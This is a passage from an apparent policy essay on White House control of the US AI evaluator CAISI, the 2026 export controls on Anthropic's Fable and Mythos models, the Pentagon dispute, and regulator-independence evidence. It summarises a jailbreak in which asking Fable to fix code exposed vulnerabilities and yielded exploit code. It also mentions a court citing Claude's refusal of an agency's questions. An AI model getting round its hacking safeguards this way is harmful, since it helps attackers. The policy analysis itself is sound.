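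None of this gives the Force authority over CAISI's tests. But all four officials Trump named to lead it come from outside the Commerce Department, which houses the government's civilian testers. Amos Toh, a lawyer at the Brennan Center for Justice, told the Associated Press that the choice of Clayton and Michael framed model safety as a national-security matter requiring secrecy and executive discretion, at the expense of consumer protection and civil rights. Ferguson's inclusion weakens that criticism slightly, because his commission enforces consumer protection law. It also puts the head of a regulator that Congress designed to be independent on a task force that answers to the president.

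### Who CAISI's officials answer to

On 12 October The Information, a technology news site, cited a White House official in reporting the plan to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House. They would report to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. Reuters relayed the story, and CNA published its summary. A senior Commerce official added that Lutnick had invited Cairncross and Kratsios to co-manage CAISI six months earlier, which would be around the time Burns lost his job. If that is true, the cabinet secretary responsible for CAISI offered to share control of it, so the White House did not have to seize it.

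The Associated Press reported on 8 November that CAISI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, citing two former officials who knew about the discussions. It did not name the office, so this may or may not be the arrangement that The Information described. The White House did not answer AP's specific questions about the centre. Each account is weak evidence by itself, but the sources, who include a current White House official, a current Commerce official and two former officials, all describe control moving toward the White House.

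An informal reporting line is especially hard for outsiders to check. A formal transfer usually produces a memorandum or a new organisation chart that Congress can ask to see. When officials start taking direction by phone from another office, there may be no document, and nobody has to sign an instruction to change or withhold a finding.

### The case for bringing the evaluator closer

The administration's main stated reason is coordination. White House spokeswoman Liz Huston told the Journal in June that many agencies were contributing to the president's AI agenda and working closely together. The White House official who spoke to The Information said that CAISI's leaders needed to be closer to where the White House makes its AI decisions because of coordination problems with Commerce.

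Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) observed that the people with the most influence over AI policy in June included Bessent, who did not directly oversee AI testing. CAISI had the test results but little influence over policy. Moving its leaders closer to the president could help them get evidence to him before he decides. UK AISI seems more influential than CAISI, and its chief technology officer also advises the prime minister on AI, which offers some support for the idea.

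But CAISI can advise a president without letting his staff decide what it publishes. Its director could attend White House meetings while the centre kept releasing its assessments.

The need for secrecy is a better argument for controlling publication. A detailed public account of what a model like Mythos can break into might help attackers, and Anthropic gave only about 40 organisations access to an early version because it was so good at hacking. Huston's statement did not give this as the reason for the halt, though the Journal linked the halt to growing concern about national security. Secrecy would justify cutting methods and dangerous details from a report, or delaying it until companies had fixed the weaknesses, but it is a much weaker reason to publish nothing for five months. It is weaker still for models that anyone can download, since attackers can test those themselves.

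Some people also told the Associated Press that being close to Trump could bring CAISI more prominence and perhaps more money. A president's support would help when Congress sets the budget. As of November, though, Congress still allocated CAISI $10 million a year.

Influence exercised through one official can also end when he leaves. Stephen Miller replaced Wiles as chief of staff on 9 November (Whisnant, 2026, *Stephen Miller takes over Trump White House as Susie Wiles shifts roles*). Later that month the administration announced that Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, would replace Cairncross. An unnamed person told the Journal that Trump had supported firing Cairncross because he lacked the credentials for the job, and that replacing him was one of Miller's first tasks. Hindustan Times' *White House Replaces Cybersecurity Official After Tech Outages*, which carried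 that story, did not say whether Davies would take over his part in running CAISI.

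## Who decided to restrict frontier models in 2026, and on what evidence?

On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic to get a licence before letting any foreign national use its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't tell which of its users were foreign nationals, so it switched both models off for everyone. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) described the licence requirement as the first time the US government had explicitly limited the release of a frontier model. A small group of senior officials made the decision in about a day, with little involvement from CAISI.

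### The order of 2 June

Ten days earlier, Trump had signed Executive Order 14409, which set up a voluntary review of frontier models. He had planned to sign a broader version on 21 May but postponed it, reportedly after calls from Sacks and other technology leaders (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*). The final version cut the government's time to review a model from 90 days to 30 (Taft, *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*).

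The order's text in the Federal Register puts the Treasury, the Pentagon and the Department of Homeland Security in charge of the review and requires them to develop a classified process for measuring a model's hacking ability. They must consult the Commerce secretary, acting through the director of NIST, among others, but the order never names CAISI. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) pointed out that the order left "covered frontier model" undefined, with a deadline of 1 August for setting the threshold. It also noted that a voluntary scheme would have gaps if major developers declined to take part.

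Nothing in the order's section on frontier models may be read to authorise mandatory licensing. But a later clause preserves all of agencies' existing legal powers, so Commerce could still use export controls. Another clause prevents anyone from enforcing the order in court, so Anthropic couldn't have sued to hold the government to its voluntary approach.

### From a warning to a letter in a day

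On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable and Mythos, which share the same underlying model. Fable, the public version, has safeguards meant to stop people using it for hacking. Mythos has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to trusted partners in Project Glasswing, a programme for finding and fixing software flaws.

Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, found a jailbreak, a way around Fable's safeguards, and told Anthropic. On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it to White House officials, who sent him to Treasury Secretary Bessent. Herrera and Nolan's sources said Jassy brought it up during a call about something else. A source in Cai and Haslett's *The whirlwind 24 hours that led to export controls on Anthropic* (2026) said instead that Amazon was responding to the administration's request for feedback. If so, officials may already have been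 looking for problems. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the National Security Agency had been pushing for emergency export controls before Fable came out.

On the morning of Friday 12 June, Bessent, Cairncross, Wiles and other officials met to discuss the model. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, then joined three calls with about half a dozen officials, including Lutnick and Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), Commerce's export-control agency. Amodei argued that the jailbreak was narrow and much less serious than one that disabled all the safeguards. A White House official told Cai and Haslett that the NSA had looked at Amazon's findings and that officials felt they had "proof".

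The two sides disagree about how much warning Anthropic had. Officials said they spent hours trying to persuade the company to withdraw Fable voluntarily. An Anthropic source told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m., gave the company 90 minutes and did not explain the threat (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026). Lutnick's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m., and users had lost access by about 10 p.m.

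Lutnick signed the letter, but he may not have made the decision. Transformer attributed the decision to a struggle for influence among people close to the president, including Sacks, Wiles, Bessent and several business leaders, with Lutnick apparently less important. Cai and Haslett's list of officials on the calls did not include Trump or anyone from CAISI. CAISI's director, Chris Fall, had reportedly been briefed on the model's capabilities, and his staff seem to have tested it days before it went offline. Transformer concluded that those tests had little effect on the outcome. Fall held technical meetings with Anthropic and administration officials the following Monday, after the controls had taken effect.

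### What Amazon found

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said that the jailbreak essentially involved asking Fable to read a particular body of code and fix its flaws, and that this had exposed a few minor, known vulnerabilities. Anthropic's fuller account, *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), added that in one case Fable had also written code showing how to exploit a vulnerability.

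Anthropic then tried the same tasks on other models. Its own Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 all found the vulnerabilities that Fable had found. Every model it tested could write the exploit, including Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's less capable models. The company also said that outside testers, including the US government and UK AISI, had helped attack Fable's safeguards for thousands of hours before its release, and that this testing had not found a universal jailbreak, one that would unlock a wide range of hacking abilities.

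If those results are right, the examples in Amazon's report gave attackers nothing they couldn't get elsewhere. But the results don't show how much more attackers could have gained by refining the technique, and the model behind Fable's safeguards was much better at hacking than GPT-5.5. An official with a day to decide could reasonably have worried about that. Anthropic also ran the comparison on its own product. The administration published no test of its own when it imposed the controls or when it lifted them.

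The jailbreak also doesn't explain why the letter covered Mythos, which Anthropic had deliberately released with fewer safeguards to a restricted group. Semafor's report *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* suggests another reason. Officials had approved a list of 111 organisations to receive an earlier version of Mythos, and Anthropic later told the officials it had added about 50 more. The administration suspected that one of the additions, a South Korean telecommunications firm, had ties to China. A source close to Anthropic told Herrera and Nolan that Anthropic quickly cut off a telecommunications firm when the government asked.

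According to Newstex's *Anthropic's Mythos ban exposes AI regulation's fault lines*, Anthropic says officials never mentioned Chinese access when they discussed the export controls. If Chinese access was the real concern, Anthropic was responding to a different accusation on the afternoon of 12 June.

### A strained legal basis

Commerce used an "is informed" letter, which lets BIS tell a single company privately that it now needs an export licence. The letter cited a regulation on military-intelligence uses by people from certain countries, including China and Russia. But Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* pointed out that the letter covered foreign nationals from every country and did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models would assist. Commerce also cited a statute that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security.

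On 18 June, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House of Representatives sent Lutnick 12 questions in a letter published by the Office of Rep. Liccardo. They asked whether Commerce had followed the same statute's requirements to consult other agencies and notify the public. In July, Kessler told a House committee that no interagency review had taken place and that the law didn't require one, according to S&P Global (2026).

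It is also doubtful that using Fable counts as an export. Under the export rules, releasing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States can count as exporting it to that person's country. But a Fable user sends a question and gets an answer without seeing the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. BIS had said that potential access to a technology is not a release, and had treated cloud computing as a service outside the rules.

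Commerce could reply that a rival can copy some of a model's abilities by collecting large numbers of its answers, a practice called distillation. The Harvard essay counters that engineers can also sometimes reconstruct a program's source code from the version that runs on a computer, yet the rules don't treat sharing that version as a deemed export. Charlie Bullock, of the Institute for Law and AI, told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was on "very shaky legal ground". The company Legion Legaltech challenged the controls in court on 23 June, and Commerce lifted them a week later.

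Congress had given the power over exports to an agency rather than to White House staff, but statutory delegation offers little insulation when the president can fire the official who receives the power. The Commerce secretary serves at the president's pleasure, so the White House could settle the matter by phone and have him sign the letter.

### How Anthropic got its models back

On 26 June Lutnick allowed a list of trusted partners to use Mythos without a licence. He wrote that he had "determined that appropriate safeguards are in place", according to *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026). Commerce removed the licence requirement for both models on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day.

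Stanciuc (2026) reported in *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* that, in exchange, Anthropic agreed to look for and deal with security risks, help write standards for later models and tell the government about malicious use. Anthropic also promised to give officials earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, and to provide staff to work beside government testers and computing power for government research. It trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases but also refused harmless coding requests more often.

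The controls therefore led Anthropic to make a repair that, according to Sacks, Amodei had refused to make on 12 June. The government did not face Kydland and Prescott's problem of the unbelievable threat, because it could keep Fable offline until Anthropic repaired it. But the government also obtained promises that had little to do with this jailbreak. Anthropic promised cooperation similar to what the June order had made voluntary, but it did so while trying to get its best product back on sale.

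Anthropic said that CAISI's researchers had tested both the original and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If so, the government's civilian testers thought highly of the safeguards that other officials had considered inadequate. Anthropic's statement is the only public evidence of this, because the White House had stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments.

### The request to OpenAI

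OpenAI was affected too. The White House asked it to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to a few government-approved partners, according to Gold's *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*. OpenAI objected that this kind of process shouldn't become "the long-term default". Officials later approved the model's release, and Transformer reported that CAISI had again been only marginally involved.

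OpenAI received a request rather than an order, but had reason to take it seriously. Kessler told the House committee that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" if they didn't follow the voluntary process. An official can get much the same result from such a request as from a licence requirement, without having to defend a legal theory or sign a letter that Congress might ask to see.

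### The Pentagon and Anthropic's own limits

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon began over the company's safety decision not to let the military use its Claude models for fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance. The Pentagon wanted to use them for any lawful purpose.

When talks failed, Trump and Hegseth designated the company a supply-chain risk on 27 February and 3 March. They also ordered all federal agencies to stop using its products permanently and banned defence contractors from doing any business with it, including non-military work. In its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the US District Court for the Northern District of California described the government's record of its reasons as "slim".

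The Pentagon had relied on two statutes, and the courts ruled differently on each. In August, Judge Rita Lin in California rejected the designation under one of them, a law about sabotage by an adversary. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explained that she also found the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against Anthropic for speaking publicly about AI policy. She issued a permanent injunction.

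On 25 September the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act covers risks from "any person", and the majority decided that it applied whether or not Anthropic had hostile intentions. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) notes that the judges relied on Claude's refusal to answer researchers' questions at one agency and on Anthropic's statement that a potential military operation would violate its terms. The dissenting judge thought the Act required malicious intent.

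The majority excused the Pentagon's failure to follow the Act's pre-exclusion procedures as harmless error. It also found that the designation resulted from Anthropic's refusal of a contract term and was unrelated to the company's public advocacy, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026). Two courts considering essentially the same facts disagreed about why the government had acted.

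On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thought a rehearing was likely because the court had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. Meanwhile, Lin's injunction is in force, but so is the surviving designation, which means the Pentagon can still exclude Anthropic's products from its contracts.

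On 20 November Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said on CNBC that Anthropic was still a risk because its terms of service forbade things the Pentagon needed. Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), which quoted him, also noted that the military had used Anthropic's models in the Iran war after the talks collapsed. Their use in combat seems inconsistent with the claim that they were too unreliable to keep, though the Pentagon may have needed time to replace them.

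A government can decline to buy a product whose conditions don't suit it. Also excluding the product from other firms' defence contracts makes it more expensive for the developer to keep its limits. Under the D.C. Circuit's reading, the Pentagon can impose that cost without showing that the developer meant any harm. Even a safety limit that no chief executive could remove would be exposed to this pressure.

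### Five criteria for an emergency decision

An official who thinks a dangerous model is already on sale can't hold months of hearings, but it is still reasonable to ask whether the government published its reasons, relied on a technical finding, treated similar models alike, offered a way to appeal and acted quickly enough. Anthropic, which had an interest in the result, asked for some of the same things when it demanded a process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts."

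The government explained the June controls poorly in public. Commerce sent its letter privately, and the public could read it only when Bloomberg published a copy four days later. Much of the official explanation came from a post on X by Sacks, an adviser rather than the official responsible. Commerce could justify keeping the jailbreak itself secret, but it could have described the kind of harm it feared without helping an attacker.

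There was some technical evidence. Amazon's researchers had shown that the technique worked, and the NSA had reportedly reviewed their findings. Kessler told Congress that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call". When asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, he said another part of Commerce was responsible for that and pointed to CAISI. His answer is hard to reconcile with Transformer's report that CAISI played a small role, or with Anthropic's account of what CAISI's researchers thought of the safeguards.

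The evidence is mixed on whether officials treated companies equally. GPT-5.5 stayed on sale even though, in Anthropic's tests, it could do everything that had alarmed officials about Fable. Kimi K2.7 could too, but American officials couldn't have used an export letter to withdraw a Chinese model. OpenAI did face a restriction on GPT-5.6, which suggests officials were worried about more than one company. They may have treated OpenAI more leniently because its model wasn't yet on the market, so a request was enough to delay it.

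Anthropic had no clear route of appeal. It could apply for a licence, but the House members had to ask what criteria Commerce would use and who would decide. The company sent engineers to Washington and negotiated with the officials who had imposed the controls. The Pentagon case shows that courts can review such a decision, but the litigation was still going on more than eight months after the designation.

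The government issued a binding letter about a day after Jassy's warning, and few independent commissions could act that quickly. It took 18 days to lift the controls completely, and in the meantime the companies using Mythos to repair their software lost access to it too. An emergency order that expired after a week unless an evaluator confirmed the danger would keep most of the speed and give officials a reason to produce evidence.

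### A security risk or a grudge?

The case for a factional motive starts with the administration's long hostility to Anthropic. Sacks had accused the company of being "woke" and of using fear to capture its regulators. The White House had reportedly forced out CAISI's new director, Collin Burns, partly out of hostility to Anthropic, his former employer. A federal judge also found that the Pentagon had retaliated against the company for its speech. In June the administration used a law poorly suited to the purpose to force Anthropic's models off the market with a few hours' warning, while a rival's comparable model stayed on sale.

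Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026) reported that Sacks denied any connection with the Pentagon dispute. His denial alone is weak evidence, but other evidence supports it. The warning came from a company with billions of dollars invested in Anthropic, and the NSA had reportedly wanted controls before Fable's release. Officials had worked with Anthropic on Mythos for weeks and had approved its first long list of partners. According to Transformer, Bessent and Wiles then pressed Commerce to help Anthropic restore access. An administration trying to ruin the company is unlikely to have done that.

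A senior White House official told Politico that the controls were "a last resort after begging them for hours", a remark repeated in IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*. On this reading, officials who disliked regulation saw a credible warning about a model already in public use, acted within a day and withdrew the controls once Anthropic had fixed the problem. Lutnick, a cabinet secretary, signed the decision, and Congress questioned one of his deputies about it five weeks later. That is a fair example of the fast, accountable direction that Kagan defended, though Lutnick's signature obscured the influence of the other officials who had pressed for the decision.

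Both readings could be partly right. The jailbreak was real, and lingering distrust from the winter may have made officials quicker to reject Amodei's explanation than they would have been to reject Altman's. The table lists evidence that would help distinguish between the two readings.

| Evidence | Expected if security drove the decision | Expected if hostility drove it |
|---|---|---|
| The NSA's review of Amazon's findings | A written analysis, finished before the letter, of how the technique could help attackers | A bare confirmation that the technique worked, or an analysis written later |
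| CAISI's test results | Serious weaknesses in Fable's original safeguards | Strong safeguards, which officials disregarded |
| Government tests of rival models | The same technique got more out of Fable than out of GPT-5.5 | No comparison, or one that officials ignored |
| Officials' messages from 11 and 12 June | Discussion of likely attacks or Chinese access | Discussion of Anthropic's politics or the Pentagon dispute |
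| Conditions for lifting the controls | Officials set them early and tied them to the flaw | Officials changed them during the talks or added unrelated demands |

Answers to the House members' 12 questions would have provided much of this evidence. The members asked for the technical evaluations behind the decision, the names of the agencies and outside experts who contributed, and the results of any tests on other models, and they offered to hear the answers in a classified setting. The next comparable jailbreak in a model from OpenAI, Google or xAI will provide more evidence, because officials will then have to decide whether to apply the same standard they applied to Fable.

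## Do independent agencies decide better in ordinary times?

No one can test how an independent commission would have handled the week of the Fable controls, but other fields have longer records. The best comes from central banks, because countries have given them very different amounts of independence and nearly all of those countries have published inflation figures. That record favours independence, though less clearly than many economists thought in the early 1990s. For safety regulators there are only a few well-documented cases, and in two of the worst the trouble came mainly from industry.

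### Scoring the independence of central banks

Cukierman, Webb and Neyapti (1992), in *Measuring the Independence of Central Banks and Its Effect on Policy Outcomes*, read the central bank laws of up to 72 countries for 1950 to 1989 and scored 16 legal provisions from 0 to 1. For example, a law scores 1 on the governor's term if the term is longer than eight years, and 0 on dismissal if the executive can dismiss the governor unconditionally. They combined the scores using weights they thought plausible.

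| Group of provisions | Weight | What earns the top score |
|---|---|---|
| The governor | 0.20 | A long term, appointment by the bank's own board, no provision for dismissal, no other government post |
| Making policy | 0.15 | The bank sets policy alone and has the last word in a conflict |
| Objectives | 0.15 | Stable prices are the main or only goal, and the bank's view of them prevails |
| Lending to the government | 0.50 | The law forbids it or limits it tightly |

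West Germany came top in the 1980s with 0.69. The United States scored 0.48, Britain 0.27 and Japan 0.18.

Industrial countries whose central banks had more legal independence tended to have lower inflation. The gap in legal independence between Japan and West Germany corresponds to a difference in inflation of about three percentage points a year. But Japan's inflation averaged 3% in the 1980s, the same as West Germany's. Cukierman and colleagues attribute this to Japan's finance ministry, which had a lot of influence over the central bank and an unusual dislike of inflation. Political control does little harm when politicians already share the goals an independent body would have.

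In developing countries, the legal score did not predict inflation, but inflation was higher where central bank governors changed more often. Argentine law gave the governor a four-year term, but by tradition he offered to resign whenever the government or even the finance minister changed, and the average governor lasted about a year. Part of the link comes from inflation causing turnover, because high inflation in one decade also predicted more departures in the next.

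A less famous result from the same study matters more for designing an AI evaluator. When the researchers separated the components of the legal score, the limits on lending accounted for the whole effect in industrial countries. The rules on appointing and dismissing the governor, on who makes policy and on the bank's goals had no detectable additional effect. *Central Bank Independence and Economic Performance*, a 2007 review by the Congressional Research Service, similarly found that across several indexes, measures of how well the law isolates a bank's board from politics had a negligible effect, which the original researchers tended to neglect.

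A ban on lending to the government stops a central bank from printing money to cover a deficit, whoever is governor, while a long term only makes it safer for the governor to refuse. But governors in industrial countries rarely left early in those decades, whatever the law allowed, so the data couldn't show much about what removal protection does when a leader threatens to fire a governor.

The case for independence became much more attractive once independent central banks appeared to deliver lower inflation with no measurable economic loss. *Central Bank Independence and Macroeconomic Performance* (Alesina and Summers, 1993) compared 16 rich countries and found that politically controlled central banks tended to produce higher and more variable inflation, but found little evidence that political control affected growth, unemployment or real interest rates. The inflation averages cover 1955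 to 1988, according to Macmillan's *Inflation and Central-Bank Independence*, a textbook chart of the paper's data.

### Did independence cause the low inflation?

A country whose voters or businesses hate inflation may both make its central bank independent by law and keep inflation down. The law itself may contribute little to the low inflation.

Posen (1995), in *Declarations Are Not Enough*, argued that banks and other financial firms are the group that matters because inflation hurts them and they have the organisation and access to lobby against it. He couldn't observe their lobbying directly, so he built an index of how united and effective it was likely to be. A country got one point if its banks could combine different kinds of financial business, another if someone other than the central bank supervised them, and a third if the country was a federation. He then subtracted the probability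 that two randomly chosen legislators belonged to different parties, because he expected national lobbies to do worse in fragmented parliaments.

Across 17 rich countries from 1950 to 1989, the index predicted both the legal independence of central banks and inflation. A rise of one standard deviation in the index was associated with annual inflation about 1.3 percentage points lower. Once Posen included the index, legal independence no longer predicted inflation.

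His index is a rough stand-in, and a federal constitution could affect inflation in ways unrelated to bankers. He did not conclude that independence is useless. A lobby can't set interest rates, so it needs an institution to do that, and the institution needs defenders when its decisions hurt people. He also disputed the idea that independence has no downside, citing research in which reducing inflation raised unemployment more in countries with more independent central banks.

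Campillo and Miron (1997), in *Why Does Inflation Differ across Countries?*, tested a longer list of explanations on 62 countries between 1973 and 1994. In the 18 richest, moving from the bottom to the top of the scale of legal independence went with inflation 7.4 points lower, a statistically significant difference. When they added eight other characteristics, including earlier inflation, public debt, trade and political stability, the estimate fell to 3.5 points and was no longer statistically significant. Across all 62 countries, more legal independence went with higher inflation, with or without the extra variables.

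That result weakens the claim but doesn't refute it. With nine explanatory variables and only 18 countries, a real effect could easily go undetected. Controlling for inflation between 1948 and 1972 may also hide part of the effect, because central bank laws change slowly and an independent bank would have kept inflation down in those years too. In the same data, Posen's rival explanation, the financial sector's opposition to inflation, also explained little of the difference between countries.

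Marginal Revolution's *What matters for central banks?* (2025) quoted a study of 37 advanced economies during the Great Moderation, the long calm before the 2008 financial crisis. Countries with better institutions overall had better results, but central bank independence had no significant effect. By then most rich countries had made their central banks independent, so there were fewer differences to study. Still, the result resembles Hanretty and Koop's finding that the job security of European regulators' heads depended more on the rule of law than on the regulators' own statutes.

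### What happened when Nixon leaned on the Fed

Comparing laws is an indirect way to study executive direction. Drechsel (2026), in *Political Pressure on the Fed*, used the daily schedules of American presidents from 1933 to 2016 to count their meetings and calls with Federal Reserve officials. He found more than 800, lasting 53 minutes on average, and 92% were with the Fed's chair. Richard Nixon had 160, and Bill Clinton's administration had six.

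A president may call the Fed because the economy is in trouble, so the number of contacts alone doesn't measure pressure. Drechsel therefore built his analysis around one well-documented episode. Nixon wanted easy money before the 1972 election, and he pressed his friend Arthur Burns, the Fed chair, to provide it. They met or spoke 17 times in each of the last two quarters of 1971, and Burns reportedly gave in.

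Drechsel used a statistical model of how interest rates, prices, output and the number of contacts move together from quarter to quarter. He defined a pressure shock as a surprise that raises the number of contacts, lowers interest rates and raises prices. He also required such shocks to be the main reason for the surge in contacts in late 1971. He could then use the model to estimate what usually follows a shock and to look for others in the rest of the period.

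A shock of ten extra contacts in a quarter lowered interest rates by about one percentage point at first and left prices 4% higher after several years. Half of Nixon's pressure, kept up for six months, would raise prices by about 7% over a decade, or roughly 0.7% a year. Output did not rise and unemployment did not fall, although an ordinary interest rate cut does stimulate the economy in the same model. Drechsel attributes the difference to people seeing a president pressure the Fed and starting to expect inflation. His measures of expected inflation rose much more after pressure than after an ordinary rate cut.

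Drechsel assumed the direction of the first move in prices when he defined the shock. The data showed how large and persistent the move was, and that output did not gain. Nixon also ended the dollar's link to gold in 1971, which could have raised prices by itself. To check this, Drechsel estimated a general inflationary shock for 1971 without the data on contacts, and it faded quickly. Adding Lyndon Johnson's pressure on the Fed in the 1960s gave results similar to those for Nixon alone. Outside those two decades, his estimates of how much pressure presidents applied are very uncertain.

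The Federal Reserve's record is better evidence about executive direction than the comparisons between countries, because it covers one institution under roughly the same law. The Federal Reserve Act already let a president remove board members only for cause when Burns was chairman. Burns had that protection and apparently still yielded to Nixon, a friend who never had to threaten to remove him.

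### Political appointees and career managers

Most agencies' performance can't be measured by a single figure like the inflation rate, but for a few years the US government graded its own programmes. George W. Bush's budget office gave each one a score from 0 to 100 based on its purpose, planning, management and results. In a 2007 article, the political scientist David Lewis used the grades of about 600 programmes to compare those run by political appointees with those run by career civil servants.

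Programmes run by appointees scored around five points lower than those run by career managers, after allowing for other differences between programmes. Appointees had more education and more experience of managing businesses or charities, but neither was associated with higher scores. Career managers had spent longer in the bureau and stayed longer in the job, both of which were associated with higher scores.

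The White House budget office graded the programmes, so its politics could have affected the scores. But because the office answers to the president, it has little reason to mark down the president's appointees, and any favouritism towards them would mean the true gap is larger. A more serious problem is that presidents may send appointees to programmes that were already struggling or that they wanted to change. Staff can also manage a programme very well while resisting the president's policy.

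The career managers Lewis studied still took orders from political appointees, so his result is better evidence for the benefits of experience than of freedom from executive direction. It is a good argument for letting an AI evaluator's director stay long enough to learn the job, which CAISI's recent directors did not, but a weaker one for letting the director make the final decision on a release.

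Anyone who hopes that a removal clause will improve safety decisions is assuming that legal protection makes agencies more independent in practice, and that this independence leads to better decisions. Hanretty and Koop found that the first link is weak on average. They did not test whether agency heads who kept their jobs made better decisions, and hardly anyone has measured the second link outside central banking.

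### Japan's nuclear regulator

Safety regulators are especially hard to assess because the event they exist to prevent may not happen for decades. A bad regulator can go years without a disaster, as Japan's did.

Until 2012 Japan's Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency belonged to the economy ministry, which also promoted nuclear power. Officials moved between regulating the industry and promoting it. In 2008 engineers at TEPCO, the company that ran the Fukushima Daiichi plant, calculated that a tsunami of more than 15 metres could reach the plant, although its defences assumed waves of about 6 metres. The company did not raise the defences, and the agency did not make it do so. TEPCO gave the agency the 2008 estimate on 7 March 2011, four days before the tsunami struck.

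An inquiry set up by Japan's parliament called the Fukushima disaster man-made and blamed collusion between the government, the regulators and the company. This is hard to call political interference in the usual sense, because no minister had to order the agency to ignore the tsunami estimate. The agency already shared the industry's reluctance to spend money on unlikely events. The ministry and the industry wanted the same thing, so capture and political control reinforced each other.

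In September 2012 Japan replaced the agency with the Nuclear Regulation Authority, which sits outside the economy ministry. The prime minister appoints its five members with parliament's consent, for five-year terms, and the law limits the grounds for dismissing them. The authority wrote much tougher standards. Only 14 reactors had restarted by the end of 2024. That November the authority rejected a reactor for the first time, at Tsuruga, because it could not rule out an active fault beneath it.

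The new body is plainly stricter and more willing to disappoint the industry. It is less clear whether it has made the right trade-off. The economists Matthew Neidell, Shinsuke Uchida and Marcella Veronesi estimated that higher electricity prices after the shutdown led people to heat their homes less and caused at least 1,280 extra deaths between 2011 and 2014. The regulator isn't solely to blame for those deaths, because the reactors began closing before it existed, and politicians, courts and local governments also kept them shut. But the estimate gives an idea of how much harm caution can do when its victims go unnoticed.

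### The American commission and the charge of over-caution

The United States separated promotion from regulation much earlier. In 1974 Congress split up the Atomic Energy Commission, which had done both, and created the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). The NRC's five members have protection from removal and serve staggered five-year terms, and no more than three can belong to the same party.

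For decades, critics of the NRC have mainly complained that it is too cautious. In 2012 it approved construction of a new nuclear plant for the first time since 1978. Cheap gas, cost overruns and the accident at Three Mile Island would have stopped many projects under any regulator, so the gap doesn't show how much the NRC contributed. But commissioners do have an incentive to be too cautious, because Congress and the public will blame them for an accident but not for the pollution from a coal plant that stayed open because a reactor was never built.

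Elected leaders have tried two remedies. One was the ADVANCE Act, which Congress passed in 2024 with votes from both parties. It told the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to rewrite its mission so that regulation would not unnecessarily limit the use of nuclear energy. The law changed the commissioners' goals but left them to judge each reactor.

Donald Trump went further in May 2025. He ordered the NRC to rewrite its rules within 18 months, to decide applications for new reactors within 18 months, and to reconsider the assumption that even very small doses of radiation carry some risk. The following month he dismissed Christopher Hanson, a Democratic commissioner he had first nominated in 2020. Hanson said the president had given no cause.

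Deadlines and a broader mission are reasonable answers to over-caution, and a president elected on a promise to build more power stations has some claim to set them. He has less claim to set the agency's view on low doses of radiation, because how harmful they are is partly a question of fact. Dismissing a commissioner without a reason is also a poor remedy for delay. The remaining members learn that their jobs depend on pleasing the president, and they have to guess which decisions will do that. It will take years to find out whether the faster NRC is also less careful, since most reactors approved now will open in the 2030s.

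### Boeing's part in certifying the 737 MAX

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had long authorised employees of aircraft makers to check on its behalf that designs met its rules. It had too few engineers to check everything itself, and the companies knew the aircraft better. Congress expanded the practice in October 2018. Later that month a Boeing 737 MAX crashed off Indonesia, and another crashed in Ethiopia in March 2019. The two crashes killed 346 people.

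In both accidents a faulty sensor triggered software called MCAS, which pushed the aircraft's nose down. Boeing had made the software more powerful during development, and it later admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about the change. A House committee also found in 2020 that FAA managers had sometimes sided with Boeing against the agency's own specialists.

None of this required a presidential order. The FAA's head has a five-year term, and stronger protection against removal would not have revealed to the agency what Boeing was concealing. The agency needed its own engineers with access to the design, and managers who would back them.

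Politics may even have helped to get the MAX grounded. After the first crash, FAA analysts estimated that the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal accidents over its lifetime if nobody fixed the problem, but the agency let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. After the second crash, China, the European Union and many other countries grounded the MAX while the FAA still called it airworthy. Trump announced the American grounding on 13 March. The FAA said that new satellite data had changed its view, so it might have acted without him. Still, the case suggests that executive direction does not always push towards less safety.

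### What carries over to AI evaluation

Much of the evidence for independent central banks can't simply be applied to a body that decides on AI releases. A central bank usually learns of a mistake within a year or two from a statistic it doesn't control, but an AI evaluator has no such statistic for the harm it prevented.

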